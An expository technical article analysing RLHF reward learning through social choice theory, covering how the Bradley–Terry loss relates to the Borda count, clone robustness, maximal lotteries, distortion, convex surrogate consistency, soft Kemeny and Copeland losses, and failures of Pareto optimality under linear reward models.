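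Some of the problem comes from the data. Suppose a is worth 0 to everyone, and b is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half. Then b is better on average, but raters choose it only half the time. They would also choose it half the time if it were worth 1 and −3, which would make it worse than a on average. No method can distinguish these two populations using only comparisons. But finding a Condorcet winner or applying Copeland's rule requires only the pairwise win rates, so the five voters' comparisons contain enough information to elect blue. Red comes first only because of the loss.

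Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran an experiment that treated two labelling instructions as two voters. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which raters compared chatbot responses for either helpfulness or harmlessness, and had GPT-3.5 relabel half of it so that the prompt did not reveal the instruction. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%. Almost any way of pooling the two instructions would give a figure in between, so this is weak evidence for the Borda count in particular. Their synthetic test is better evidence because the true utilities are known. In that test, the learned scores closely followed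 the Borda count and departed from average utility.

One remedy is to train the model to output a distribution of scores for each response, then rank responses by a very low percentile of that distribution, so that disagreement counts against a response. The better of two versions ranked the harmful response higher 13.4% of the time. It was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

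### When raters see some pairs more often

Real comparison data rarely include every pair equally often. Suppose a developer draws the two alternatives in each comparison independently, choosing a with probability m(a), so that N(a, b) is proportional to m(a) · m(b). Dividing a's equation by m(a) leaves a weighted version of W that is the same for every alternative, so the earlier argument still works. The loss therefore ranks alternatives by their win rate against an opponent drawn from m. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove this for a loss with weights of the same form.

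With the five voters, red has the higher win rate only if green makes up more than 20% of the draws. Under equal sampling, green's share is a third, so red comes first. If the developer cuts that share to 10%, blue comes first, even though the voters' preferences are the same.

If the developer does not draw the two alternatives independently, the loss can even reverse a unanimous preference. Take three voters with the rankings a, b, d, c; c, a, b, d; and d, c, a, b. All three prefer a to b. Suppose raters compare only a with c, c with d, and d with b. In each of these pairs, the first alternative wins a third of the time. Scores match all three rates exactly when the first alternative in each pair scores ln 2, or 0.69, below the second. The score of a is then 2.08 below that of b, so the model predicts that b beats a 89% of the time. Adding direct comparisons of a with b narrows the gap,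 but b stays ahead until raters make them a third as often as they compare each of the other pairs.

With independent draws, the Bradley–Terry loss cannot rank b above a if everyone prefers a to b. Anyone who prefers b to a third alternative also prefers a to it, so a does at least as well as b against every other alternative, and a beats b when the two are compared.

### Near-copies of an alternative

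A language model may produce many responses that differ only in a word or two. Social choice theory has an axiom for such cases, independence of clones, which Tideman introduced in 1987. Roughly, adding a copy of a candidate must not change who wins, except that one copy may take another's place. The Borda count and the Bradley–Terry loss both violate this axiom.

Procaccia and colleagues show this with three types of rater and three alternatives. Alternative a beats b 64% of the time and c 45% of the time, while b beats c 64% of the time. Counting 0.5 for each alternative against itself, the win rates sum to 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding an exact copy of c provides no new information about a and b, but it raises a's total by 0.45 to 2.04 and b's by 0.64 to 2.14, which puts b ahead of a.

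Adding copies of the leading alternative can make it lose the lead. With the five voters, three extra copies of red reduce green to one alternative in six. This is below the 20% that red needs to stay ahead, so blue takes the lead.

Procaccia and colleagues require the scores to be stable, not just the winner. They call a method robust to approximate clones if adding an alternative changes every score by an arbitrarily small amount, as long as the new alternative is close enough to an existing one. Closeness could mean the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts. The definition assumes enough data for the observed win rates to match the true ones.

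To limit the effect of near-copies, Procaccia and colleagues weight each alternative by the share of the space of alternatives that lies closer to it than to any other alternative in the data, then multiply the loss for each pair by both weights. For example, if the space is a unit square and the data contain the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last corner at (0.9, 1) gives that corner 0.025 and the copy 0.395, while the other two weights drop only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The two near-copies together therefore have roughly the influence that the single corner had. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is robust to approximate clones if each rater's scores change at a bounded rate with distance.

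Procaccia and colleagues compared the ordinary and weighted losses on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater who care to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the ordinary loss, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art overtook it when near-copies were added. With the weighted loss, the averages barely changed. They present this as a demonstration and draw no conclusion about how common the problem is in practice.

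Even with the repair, the developer's choices determine whether red or blue wins. The weighted loss ranks alternatives by their weighted win rates, so with equal weights it is the ordinary loss and red wins again. With other weights, the result depends on how much of the space lies closest to green, and therefore on how the developer defines the space and measures distance in it.

### Maximal lotteries as a different target

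Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose maximal lotteries, a voting rule that depends on neither sampling nor copies. It returns a probability for each alternative instead of a single winner. The margin of x over y is the share of raters who prefer x minus the share who prefer y. One lottery beats another if an alternative drawn from the first has a positive expected margin over one drawn from the second. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats, and finding one means solving a two-player zero-sum game. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this rule is approximated by Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model so that its responses are preferred at least half the time over those of any other model.

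The lottery gives a Condorcet winner probability 1, so the five voters get blue. The margins do not depend on how often raters compare a pair, so green's share of the comparisons stops mattering once each pair has enough comparisons. In the clone example, the majorities form a cycle (a beats b, b beats c and c beats a), and the lottery gives a 42%, b 15% and c 42%. A copy of c takes part of c's 42% and does not change the probabilities of a and b.

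Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that maximal lotteries, unlike the Borda count, violate monotonicity, the axiom that an alternative's probability must not fall when voters rank it higher. In the clone example, if a's win rate over b rose from 64% to 70% and nothing else changed, a's probability would drop from 42% to 36%. When there are only two responses and 51% of raters prefer one, both maximal lotteries and the Borda count give that response probability 1. Kim and colleagues propose a method that instead estimates each group's size from the comparisons and gives the group's favourite a probability related to that size.

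Maximal lotteries, like any rule based on win rates, depend on who the raters are and which prompts they see. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) addresses this by choosing the lottery with the highest worst-case win probability over a set of plausible margins.

### How much average utility is at stake

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the two rules by average utility, a standard neither was designed to meet. Each user has a utility u between 0 and 1 for each alternative, and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A larger β means more consistent choices. At β = 5, a user has a 99.3% chance of picking an alternative worth 1 over one worth 0. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited data.

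If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 2.53 at β = 5. A simple case comes close to this. Suppose x is worth 1 to 2.4% of users and 0 to everyone else, while y is worth 0.01 to everyone. The average utility of x is 2.4 times that of y, but y wins 50.04% of the comparisons, so both the Borda count and maximal lotteries choose y. The users who want x prefer it by 99 times as much as the others prefer y, but this makes them only about 39 times as likely to depart from an even split. The logistic curve flattens strong preferences.

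The distortion of maximal lotteries is approximately β/2 for large β, which matches the lower bound. The distortion of the Borda count is at least about β and at most of order β². Some inconsistency in users' choices is useful here, because users who waver between two alternatives reveal that they care little about the difference. In the classical theory, where voters always choose what they prefer, distortion necessarily grows with the number of alternatives.

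The difference widens when training must keep a language model close to its original behaviour, as developers usually require. Maximal lotteries keep their guarantee under this limit, but the distortion of RLHF with Bradley–Terry scores can grow exponentially with β. It has no upper bound if the developer does not draw the two responses in each comparison independently. These are worst cases, so a typical reward model may have much lower distortion.

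### One label per comparison

The main reply to the majority objection comes from Xiao and colleagues (2025). As Dong, Yu and Poupart summarise it in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), RLHF satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and the Condorcet principle if a single evaluator labels each pairwise comparison.

When every pair of alternatives gets exactly one label and each alternative has its own score, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks alternatives by their number of wins. Each label is then its pair's majority, so an alternative's win total is the number of opponents it beats, which is its Copeland score. With k alternatives, a Condorcet winner has k − 1 wins and every other alternative has fewer, so the loss puts it first. If the labels form a ranking, the win totals run from k − 1 down to 0 in the same order, and the loss reproduces that ranking.

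However, these are majorities among the labels, which can differ from majorities among the people. Suppose a developer picks one of the five colour voters at random, separately for each pair, to label it. Red always beats green, while blue beats each of the others with probability 0.6. Blue therefore wins both its contests with probability 0.36, and red wins both with probability 0.40. With the remaining probability of 0.24, the labels form a cycle and all three colours tie. Both axioms hold in every case, but red comes first more often than blue, even though most voters prefer blue to red.

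The assumption also matters less when a reward model treats similar responses alike. Dong and colleagues show that if a model's internal representation does not distinguish certain responses, the model in effect fits the average win rate over all the comparisons it treats as the same. Suppose a thousand prompts each offer essentially the same choice between red, blue and green, with one label per pair. A model that treats them as a single choice has a thousand labels per pair, with win rates close to 40%, 60% and 100%, and it again ranks red first. The reply thus applies to a model that scores every response separately, whereas developers train reward models to apply what they learn from some responses to others.

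## Why convex losses can miss the majority ranking

Of the five voters, two rank the options red, green, blue and three rank them blue, red, green. The Bradley–Terry loss puts red first, although blue is the Condorcet winner. Most of the usual alternatives to this loss are also convex, meaning that the loss at the average of two lists of scores is never higher than the average of their two losses. Every local minimum of a convex loss is therefore a global minimum.

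The table shows where three common convex losses reach their minimum for the five voters. For each judgement, d is the preferred colour's score minus the other colour's score.

| Loss | Term for each judgement | Red's score minus blue's at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry (logistic) | ln(1 + e^(−d)) | 0.31 |
| Exponential | e^(−d) | 0.22 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − d) | 0 |

The exponential loss also puts red first, and the hinge loss leaves red and blue tied, so none of the three losses ranks blue first. Whether any convex loss can do better depends on what counts as the right ranking.

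### Consistency with pairwise disagreement

A natural target is to minimise a ranking's pairwise disagreements with the voters, as Kemeny's rule does. The ranking blue, red, green has four disagreements with the five voters, because the two minority voters each put both red and green above blue. The Bradley–Terry order, red, blue, green, has five, because three voters put blue above red and two put green above blue. When the pairwise majorities form a ranking, as they do here, that ranking has the fewest disagreements.

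*The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013) uses a more general version of this target. A judgement need not cover every item, and each preference in it can carry a weight. The target is the total weight of the preferences that the scores contradict.

For a given population of judgements, minimising the expected surrogate loss gives each item a score, and sorting by score gives a ranking. The surrogate is consistent with this target if that ranking has the lowest possible expected disagreement for every population, so one counterexample is enough to show that it is inconsistent.

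Some losses have no minimum, so Duchi and colleagues state the condition in terms of limits. Whenever the expected surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value, the expected disagreement must approach its lowest value too. For a finite number of items, this is usually equivalent to a simpler condition called calibration. For each population, the expected surrogate loss of any scores that produce a suboptimal ranking must exceed the lowest possible value by at least some fixed positive amount.

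Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved that, with two items, a convex function of d is calibrated exactly when it has a negative slope at d = 0. All three losses in the table pass this test. The Bradley–Terry loss therefore puts blue ahead of red when there is no green, and An and colleagues give a general formula for the gap. With a third item, a convex loss that passes the test can still miss the majority ranking.

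### Failures when the right ranking is obvious

An inconsistent loss might still work whenever the data clearly favour one ranking. Duchi and colleagues test this with a low-noise condition. The net preference for a over b is the total weight of judgements for a minus the total weight for b. The condition requires that whenever a beats b and b beats c, the net preference for a over c is at least the net preference for a over b plus that for b over c. Majorities then cannot form a cycle, and the right ranking is clear from the data.

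Here is a small case that meets the condition:

| Pair | Judgements | Net preference |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 2 to 0 | 2 |
| b over c | 2 to 1 | 1 |
| a over c | 10 to 6 | 4 |

The majority ranking is a, b, c, but minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss gives c a score 0.15 higher than b's. The loss converts win rates into gaps between scores. Item c wins 6 of its 16 comparisons with a, which keeps its score close to a's, while b never beats a, which pushes its score far below a's. The comparisons with a outweigh the direct comparisons between b and c, which b wins.

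Duchi and colleagues prove that every loss that adds up a convex function of d over the judgements fails on some low-noise population, however it weights strong and weak preferences. They prove the same for convex losses that require a larger gap between scores when the preference is stronger.

For the Bradley–Terry loss, this result matters mostly when raters judge some pairs more often than others. Suppose raters judge every pair equally often and the low-noise condition holds. If a beats b, then a's net preference over every third item is at least as large as b's. The Borda order therefore agrees with every majority, and the Bradley–Terry loss produces the correct ranking. The five voters do not meet the low-noise condition, because blue's net preference over green is 1 and the condition would require 6.

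### Why no convex loss works in general

Condorcet's three voters, with the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, show how convexity conflicts with pairwise disagreement. On these ballots, any convex loss that treats all alternatives alike reaches its lowest possible value when all three have the same score. Rotating any set of scores, so that B gets A's score, C gets B's and A gets C's, leaves the loss unchanged, because the same rotation turns the three ballots into one another. Averaging the original scores with their two rotations gives all three alternatives the same score, and by convexity the loss is no higher than before.

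Moving A slightly above C, and C slightly above B, can raise the loss by an arbitrarily small amount. But the resulting ranking, A, C, B, has five disagreements with these voters, while A, B, C has only four. A suboptimal ranking can therefore come arbitrarily close to the lowest loss, which calibration rules out.

Duchi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the difficulty of computing the best ranking. Finding scores that minimise expected disagreement is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in time polynomial in the number of items. Standard algorithms can minimise most convex functions in polynomial time. Minimising a consistent convex loss of this kind would therefore solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time and imply P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

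This second argument rests on an unproved assumption, but a later result does not. According to Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, Calauzènes and colleagues showed in 2012 that no convex loss is calibrated for pairwise disagreement if the method learns one score per item and sorts by it, as reward models do.

Ramaswamy and Agarwal prove that, with any convex loss, the number of values a method would have to learn instead of one score per item grows at least with the square of the number of items. One value per pair is enough, because the expected disagreement of a ranking depends only on the net preference for each pair. With 100 items, that means 4,950 values instead of 100 scores. A method can learn them all with a convex loss such as squared error, but the hard computation then moves from training to finding the ranking that contradicts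 them least.

### Why NDCG escapes

Search engines often use a different target, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Each user grades every item for relevance, and a ranking earns more for a relevant item near the top. If item j has grade s and position p in the ranking, it contributes

(2^s − 1) / log(1 + p)

The sum over all items, divided by the highest sum that any ranking could reach for that user, is the NDCG.

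In a given ranking, an item's position p is the same for all users, so one can divide each user's gains (2^s − 1) by that user's highest sum and then average them over users. This gives one average per item, and the best ranking sorts the items by these averages. A loss therefore only has to yield this order when minimized, and several convex losses do. Squared error, for example, is minimized by the averages themselves.

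The emphasis on the top of the list doesn't explain why NDCG is easy, because mean average precision and expected reciprocal rank share that emphasis, and Calauzènes and colleagues found that neither has a calibrated convex loss that works with sorting. Under expected reciprocal rank, a user reads down the list and stops at the first satisfactory item, so an item's value depends on the items above it. Duchi and colleagues show that if the items' relevance scores are statistically independent, sorting by one number per item again gives the best ranking under this target.

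NDCG still fails to rank blue above red in the five-voter example. Suppose each voter grades their favourite colour 2, the next 1 and the last 0, which gives gains of 3, 1 and 0. Red scores 9 (two times 3 plus three times 1), blue also scores 9 (three times 3) and green scores 2. Red and blue tie, although a majority prefers blue. NDCG has consistent convex losses because it adds up points for positions, much as the Borda count does, rather than counting head-to-head wins.

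It also requires every user to grade every item, which is expensive and often unrealistic. Duchi and colleagues therefore propose pooling the partial judgements of k people on each search query into a fuller structure, such as a list of scores, and then training on that structure with a consistent loss. They prove that the result approaches the optimum for the chosen target if k grows at a suitable rate as data accumulate. The method needs many judgements of the same query, so it has nothing to pool when each prompt has only one.

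### How large the error can be

An inconsistent loss fails in at least some cases, and *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates* (Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin, 2018) studies how badly. It uses a calibration function H(ε), which is the smallest gap between the surrogate loss and its minimum across all populations and scores whose result is at least ε worse than optimal on the target. If H(ε) is zero, even perfect training may leave an error of ε. The largest such ε is the error that a developer has to accept in the worst case, and it is zero for a consistent loss.

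The number of training steps in their guarantee is proportional to 1/H(ε)², so a loss with a larger H needs fewer steps. Struminsky and colleagues find that this can create a trade-off in classification when the categories form a tree, because a simpler set of scores has some unavoidable error but reaches its best result sooner. They also study ranking by mean average precision, but not pairwise disagreement.

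Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss can produce a ranking with substantially more pairwise disagreements than the majority ranking. Suppose 65 of 100 voters rank blue, red, green and 35 rank red, green, blue. The Borda scores are 135 for red, 130 for blue and 35 for green, so the loss puts red first even though 65 voters prefer blue to red. The resulting ranking of red, blue, green has 100 pairwise disagreements with the voters, while the majority ranking of blue, red, green has 70.

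Adding alternatives can make the problem worse. Suppose we replace green with eight shades of green that every voter keeps together in the same order. Red can then win the Borda count by 811 to 801 even though 89 of 100 voters rank blue first. The Bradley–Terry order has 177 disagreements, against 99 for the majority ranking. These profiles are deliberately extreme, and there is no evidence that errors of this size are common. But they show that even a very large majority for blue does not guarantee that blue ranks first.

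### A smooth count of disagreements

If no convex loss works, one can give up convexity. The count of disagreements jumps by one when two scores change order, and a sigmoid curve turns this jump into a slope. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, and An and colleagues, who call it soft Kemeny, both use the loss

L(r) = Σ n(a ≻ b) · σ((r(b) − r(a)) / τ)

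where σ is the logistic function, as before, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. A judgement adds almost nothing to the loss if the scores agree with it by a wide margin, and almost exactly 1 if they contradict it by a wide margin. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the cost of a contradicted judgement keeps growing with the gap.

If we add independent Gumbel noise of scale τ to every score and sort the results, b ends up above a with probability σ((r(b) − r(a))/τ). So L(r) is the expected number of disagreements between the voters and this noisy ranking.

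L(r) is therefore at least the number of disagreements in the best ranking. The loss is also consistent. With m alternatives, the most likely noisy ranking is the one without noise, so its probability is at least 1/m!. If that ranking is suboptimal, the loss exceeds its lowest possible value by at least 1/m!.

For the five voters, the terms for each pair combine because σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1, and the loss becomes

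4 + σ((red − blue)/τ) + σ((green − blue)/τ) + 5 · σ((green − red)/τ)

Raising blue's score always lowers this sum. Lanctot and colleagues prove that this holds for every Condorcet winner. Without limits on the scores, the loss therefore has no minimum. It approaches 4, the number of disagreements in the majority ranking, as blue's score rises ever further above red's and red's above green's. An and colleagues prove that the minimisers lead to Kemeny's ranking as the temperature falls to zero, but they assume that minimisers exist. When there is a Condorcet winner, minimisers exist only if the scores are limited in some way.

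### What the temperature does

The temperature sets how much noise affects the ranking. The table compares two lists of scores for the five voters. The first is the Bradley–Terry solution with green's score set to 0, and the second is the same list with red's and blue's scores swapped.

| Scores | Loss at τ = 1 | Loss at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Red 1.55, blue 1.24, green 0 | 5.68 | 4.96 |
| Red 1.24, blue 1.55, green 0 | 5.72 | 4.04 |

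At a temperature of 1, the scores with red first have the lower loss, even though their ranking has 5 disagreements and the ranking with blue first has 4. At 0.1, the losses are close to these counts, and the scores with blue first have the lower loss.

If the scores must stay within a fixed range, the outcome depends on the width of the range divided by the temperature. For the five voters, the critical ratio is 2.89. Below it, minimizing the loss gives red and blue the maximum score, so they tie. Above it, blue alone has the highest score. Lanctot and colleagues use a range of 0 to 100 and a temperature of 1 for most of their experiments on real ballots. With those settings, blue gets 100, red 50.8 and green 0.

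The tie arises because the middle of the sigmoid curve is nearly straight. When the temperature is high compared with the range, the loss adds up each alternative's wins minus its losses, as the Borda count does. Red (seven wins, three losses) and blue (six wins, four losses) both have more wins than losses, so both go to the upper limit. Lanctot and colleagues note that alternatives can tie at the top even when only one of them is a Condorcet winner.

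If the scores have no limits, the temperature has no effect on which ranking is best. Doubling the temperature and all the scores leaves the loss unchanged, so each ranking can still reach the same loss. The temperature changes only the speed of training. Lanctot and colleagues ran gradient descent on the five-voter profile with a learning rate of 0.01. It reached the majority ranking in 289 steps at a temperature of 0.5, 1,158 steps at 1 and 4,661 steps at 2. Each doubling of the temperature takes about four times as many steps, because the slopes are half as steep and the scores have to move twice as far.

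These runs start with all scores equal, so the sigmoid has the same slope for every pair. The first steps therefore move each colour's score in proportion to its wins minus losses, which puts red ahead. At a temperature of 1, red's lead grows to about a quarter of a point before blue overtakes it near step 1,158. A developer who stopped the run before then would get red, the Borda winner.

### Flat slopes and false minima

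The sigmoid is almost flat far from its centre. If the scores contradict a judgement by ten points at a temperature of 1, the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss is almost 1, so training corrects the error quickly. The slope of the soft Kemeny loss is 0.000045. An and colleagues point out that pairs in the correct order stop influencing training once their scores are far apart, which fits the idea of counting disagreements. But because the curve is symmetric, pairs in the wrong order also stop influencing training.

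If training on the five voters started with red at 20, blue at 10 and green at 0, a step with a learning rate of 0.01 would reduce red's lead by about a millionth of a point. In practice the run would make almost no progress, although it would not be at a false minimum, since blue's score would keep rising.

The loss can also have true local minima at rankings other than the best one. In the earlier example with near-copies, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. The best ranking is a, b, c, with 1.27 disagreements per rater. If scores are limited to between 0 and 10 and the temperature is 1, every small permitted change from b at 10, c at about 4.5 and a at 0 raises the loss, although this ranking has 1.45 disagreements per rater. Moving a above c and b would give the best ranking, but the loss rises before it falls.

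Minimising disagreement is NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, no consistent loss can be easy to minimise for every population. Lanctot and colleagues also tried a solver that searches for the global minimum within a chosen tolerance. With up to four alternatives, it did about as well as gradient descent, but with five it often failed for numerical reasons.

### Soft Copeland

An and colleagues propose a second loss, meant to imitate Copeland's count of head-to-head victories. For a comparison with score gap Δ and label y (1 if the rater prefers the first alternative and −1 otherwise), the loss is

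−y · tanh(β(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)) + (λ/2) · Δ²

The tanh term levels off as the gap grows, and β sets how sharply. The last term penalises large gaps so that the loss has a minimum. An and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, this minimum always ranks the majority's choice ahead.

With several alternatives, however, this loss approximates Kemeny's rule instead of Copeland's. Averaging y over the raters gives the size of the majority, so pairs with larger majorities have more weight in the sum. If the scores are far apart and λ is tiny, the sum over all pairs equals the number of disagreements, up to a constant and a scale factor.

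In an election with four alternatives, a beats b and c by three votes each, b beats c by three, d beats a by five, and b and c each beat d by one. Copeland's rule elects a and b, which have two victories each. But the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with voters is d, a, b, c, because it overrides only the two one-vote majorities. When scores are well separated, this order also has a lower soft Copeland loss than any order that starts with a or b.

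An and colleagues prove that a smooth score approaches a Copeland count in the limit. But that count is based on victories under the model's own scores, so it reflects the ranking the model has already learned rather than the results of the voters' pairwise choices.

### Tests on simulated and real rankings

An and colleagues compared the losses on simulated preferences over five, seven and nine alternatives, giving each alternative its own free score. They varied the temperature and measured how often each loss found the Copeland winner and how far its ranking was from Kemeny's. In their plots, soft Kemeny is consistently closer to Kemeny's ranking than the Bradley–Terry loss, and soft Copeland finds the Copeland winner when the majorities are stable. The second result cannot distinguish Copeland's rule from Kemeny's, because both elect the Condorcet winner when there is one.

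They also report that the ranking learned with the Bradley–Terry loss stays far from Kemeny's even when the preferences come from a single consistent utility scale. This is odd because, if win rates rise with the difference in utility and every pair appears equally often, the scores that exactly minimize the loss put the options in the right order. Sampling noise or incomplete training is a more likely cause than the loss itself.

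Lanctot and colleagues have stronger evidence because they used real rankings. They took 12,680 profiles from PrefLib, a public archive of elections, sports results and other rankings, and trained scores by gradient descent. For the 865 profiles with at most ten alternatives, they also computed Kemeny's ranking exactly. On average, the learned ranking and Kemeny's differed on 0 to 4.3% of pairs, depending on the number of alternatives. The highest average was for profiles with six alternatives, where they differed on about 0.6 of the 15 pairs.

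| Alternatives in the profile | Share of Condorcet winners ranked first |
|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 100% |
| 6 to 10 | 94% to 99% |
| 11 to 500 | 92% to 99% |
| More than 500 | 56% |

A Condorcet winner always has the highest possible score at the loss's global minimum within the allowed range. Apart from ties, the misses in the table therefore come from the optimisation, not the loss. These misses are rare with up to 500 alternatives, but beyond that the guarantee about the minimum is little help in predicting what training finds.

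An exact answer can often be computed for short lists. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses Soft Condorcet Optimization to combine the rankings of 16 game-playing programs across up to 360 games, on the grounds that an exact search would have to cover 16!, or about 21 trillion, rankings. A standard shortcut only has to consider 65,536 groups of programs. The best order for a group at the top of the list does not depend on how the rest are ordered, so an algorithm can build the answer from smaller groups to larger ones.

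The smooth loss is more useful when the list is long and most comparisons are missing. Lanctot and colleagues simulated tournaments with 20 players and four players per game. When at least 59% of the pairs had never met, their method recovered the true ranking better than the alternatives they tried.

Their largest test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, with 52,958 human players in total. They trained on 28,049 games and predicted the order of finish in the other 3,000. Each game has 21 pairs of players, so random guessing would order 10.5 pairs wrongly on average.

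| Method | Average pairs wrong per game |
|---|---|
| Convex alternative (Fenchel–Young loss) | 8.05 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 8.10 |
| Elo ratings | 8.34 |
| Copeland's rule | 8.34 |
| Plurality | 8.57 |

Elo, the chess rating system, fits the same model as the Bradley–Terry loss. The smooth count of disagreements beats Elo by about a quarter of a pair per game, but the Fenchel–Young loss does best. It is convex and matches each player's expected position to the average position in the data. On the five-voter profile, it ranks red first. With so few games per player, consistency with pairwise disagreement did not determine which method predicted new games best.

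## How a restricted reward model can overrule unanimity

When raters compare all pairs equally often and each alternative's score can be set independently, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss ranks alternatives by number of wins and so satisfies Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues credit Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia with an earlier proof of Pareto optimality for models that can give every alternative any score. They prove that this guarantee no longer holds when the reward model is linear.

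This is why the summary table in *Differential Voting* can list the loss as Pareto-optimal, while Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that this kind of reward learning "can fail natural axioms for aggregating rankings", citing Ge and colleagues among others. Developers cannot rely on setting each response's score independently, because a reward model must also score new responses.

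### Linear social choice

Ge and colleagues study a setting they call linear social choice. A linear reward model scores each alternative by a weighted sum of its features, and each voter ranks the alternatives by a similar sum with their own weights. The features could come from a language model whose parameters stay fixed, so that training adjusts only the reward model's weights.

A linear model can express only a small share of all rankings. With two features, each pair of alternatives divides the possible weight vectors along a line through the origin. Ten alternatives have 45 pairs, and 45 such lines create at most 90 sectors, so the model can express at most 90 of about 3.6 million rankings.

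Some Condorcet winners can never come first. Suppose there are three features and seven alternatives. Six of these have a single non-zero feature, equal to 1 or −1, and the seventh, a*, has 1/4 on every feature. If the largest absolute value of any weight is M, a* scores at most 3M/4, while one of the other six scores M, so a* never comes first. Yet if three voters each care almost entirely about a different feature, all of them rank a* second, and it beats every other alternative by at least two votes to one.

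In this setting, a linear model can always respect unanimous preferences, because each voter's own ranking is expressible and agrees with all of them. Pareto optimality therefore needs no exception for rankings that the model cannot express, unlike pairwise majority consistency. However, the weights that minimise the loss may still produce a ranking that violates a unanimous preference.

### Six alternatives and two groups

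The theorem of Ge and colleagues covers losses that sum ℓ(r(b) − r(a)) over every case where a voter prefers a to b, where ℓ is never negative. The function ℓ must fall below ℓ(0) somewhere, since otherwise setting all weights to zero would minimise the loss. It must also be either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing. With a linear reward model, every such loss violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency on some profile. The Bradley–Terry, exponential and hinge losses all meet these conditions.

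The proof uses six alternatives and two groups of voters. In the version below, two thirds of the voters have weights (1, 3) and one third have weights (−1, 0).

| Alternative | Features | Value to the larger group | Value to the smaller group | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
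| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All voters prefer c′ to c, but the weights that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss put c above c′. The model predicts that c′ wins 49% of its comparisons with c, although it wins all of them. The result also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the larger group's ranking is the majority ranking and a linear model can express it. (Ge and colleagues print the weights (1, 1) for the larger group. These would put c above c′, so the example needs a larger second weight, such as 3.)

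The explanation begins with a, b and c alone, which the groups rank in opposite orders. With two features, a linear model can still give these three any scores, up to a constant. The loss is lowest when a scores 0.94, b 0.47 and c 0, which requires the weights (0.47, 0). The first feature alone produces these scores, so the second gets no weight, even though the larger group cares about it most.

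Adding an exact copy of each alternative repeats each of these comparisons four times, which leaves the best weights unchanged. Ge and colleagues then shift the copies slightly so that everyone prefers c′ to c. A small shift can change the best weights only a little, here to (0.42, 0.09). The larger group prefers c′ because it has more of the second feature, and the smaller group prefers it because it has less of the first. The learned weights reward the first feature and nearly ignore the second, so the model ranks c above c′.

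Raters could correct the error by comparing c′ with c more than 4.3 times as often as any other pair.

### A limited budget of weight

Hollender and Kraiczy isolate the cause in an example with one voter. The voter's weights are (0.5, 1), and the alternatives are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The voter values these at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, and so ranks them a, c, b. The model's weight vector must have length 1.

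| Judgement | Distance between the alternatives | Loss with the voter's own weights, scaled to length 1 | Lowest total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1.00 | 0.494 | 0.314 |
| a over c | 1.10 | 0.512 | 0.289 |
| c over b | 0.14 | 0.671 | 0.741 |
| Total | | 1.677 | 1.344 |

The loss is lowest at weights of about (0.998, 0.055). These give c a score of −0.094 and b a score of 0, so the model ranks b above c, the opposite of the only voter's ranking. Any weights of length 1 that score c at least as high as b have a loss of at least 1.495.

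Because the weight vector has a fixed length, putting more weight on one feature means putting less on the other. A judgement's influence on the weights is proportional to the distance between the two feature vectors, so the comparison between c and b, which are close together, has little influence. Moving weight to the first feature reduces the loss on the two long comparisons by 0.40 and increases it on the short one by only 0.07. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the length limit as a budget and say that long comparisons and common directions have more influence on how it is divided.

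In this example, the minimiser ranks all three alternatives correctly if the weight vector can be longer than 4.3. If the length is limited to 1, the voter would have to make the judgement of c over b more than 7.3 times as often as each of the other judgements to get the correct ranking.

Training can impose such a budget without an explicit limit. When voters disagree about a pair, the loss rises if the two scores move too far apart in either direction, so disagreement limits the size of the weights. In the example with six alternatives, voters split two to one on every pair except c′ and c. But disagreement alone does not make the model overrule unanimity. If there are only three alternatives, not all on one line, and every pair is compared, the scores can effectively take any values and any minimiser respects unanimity.

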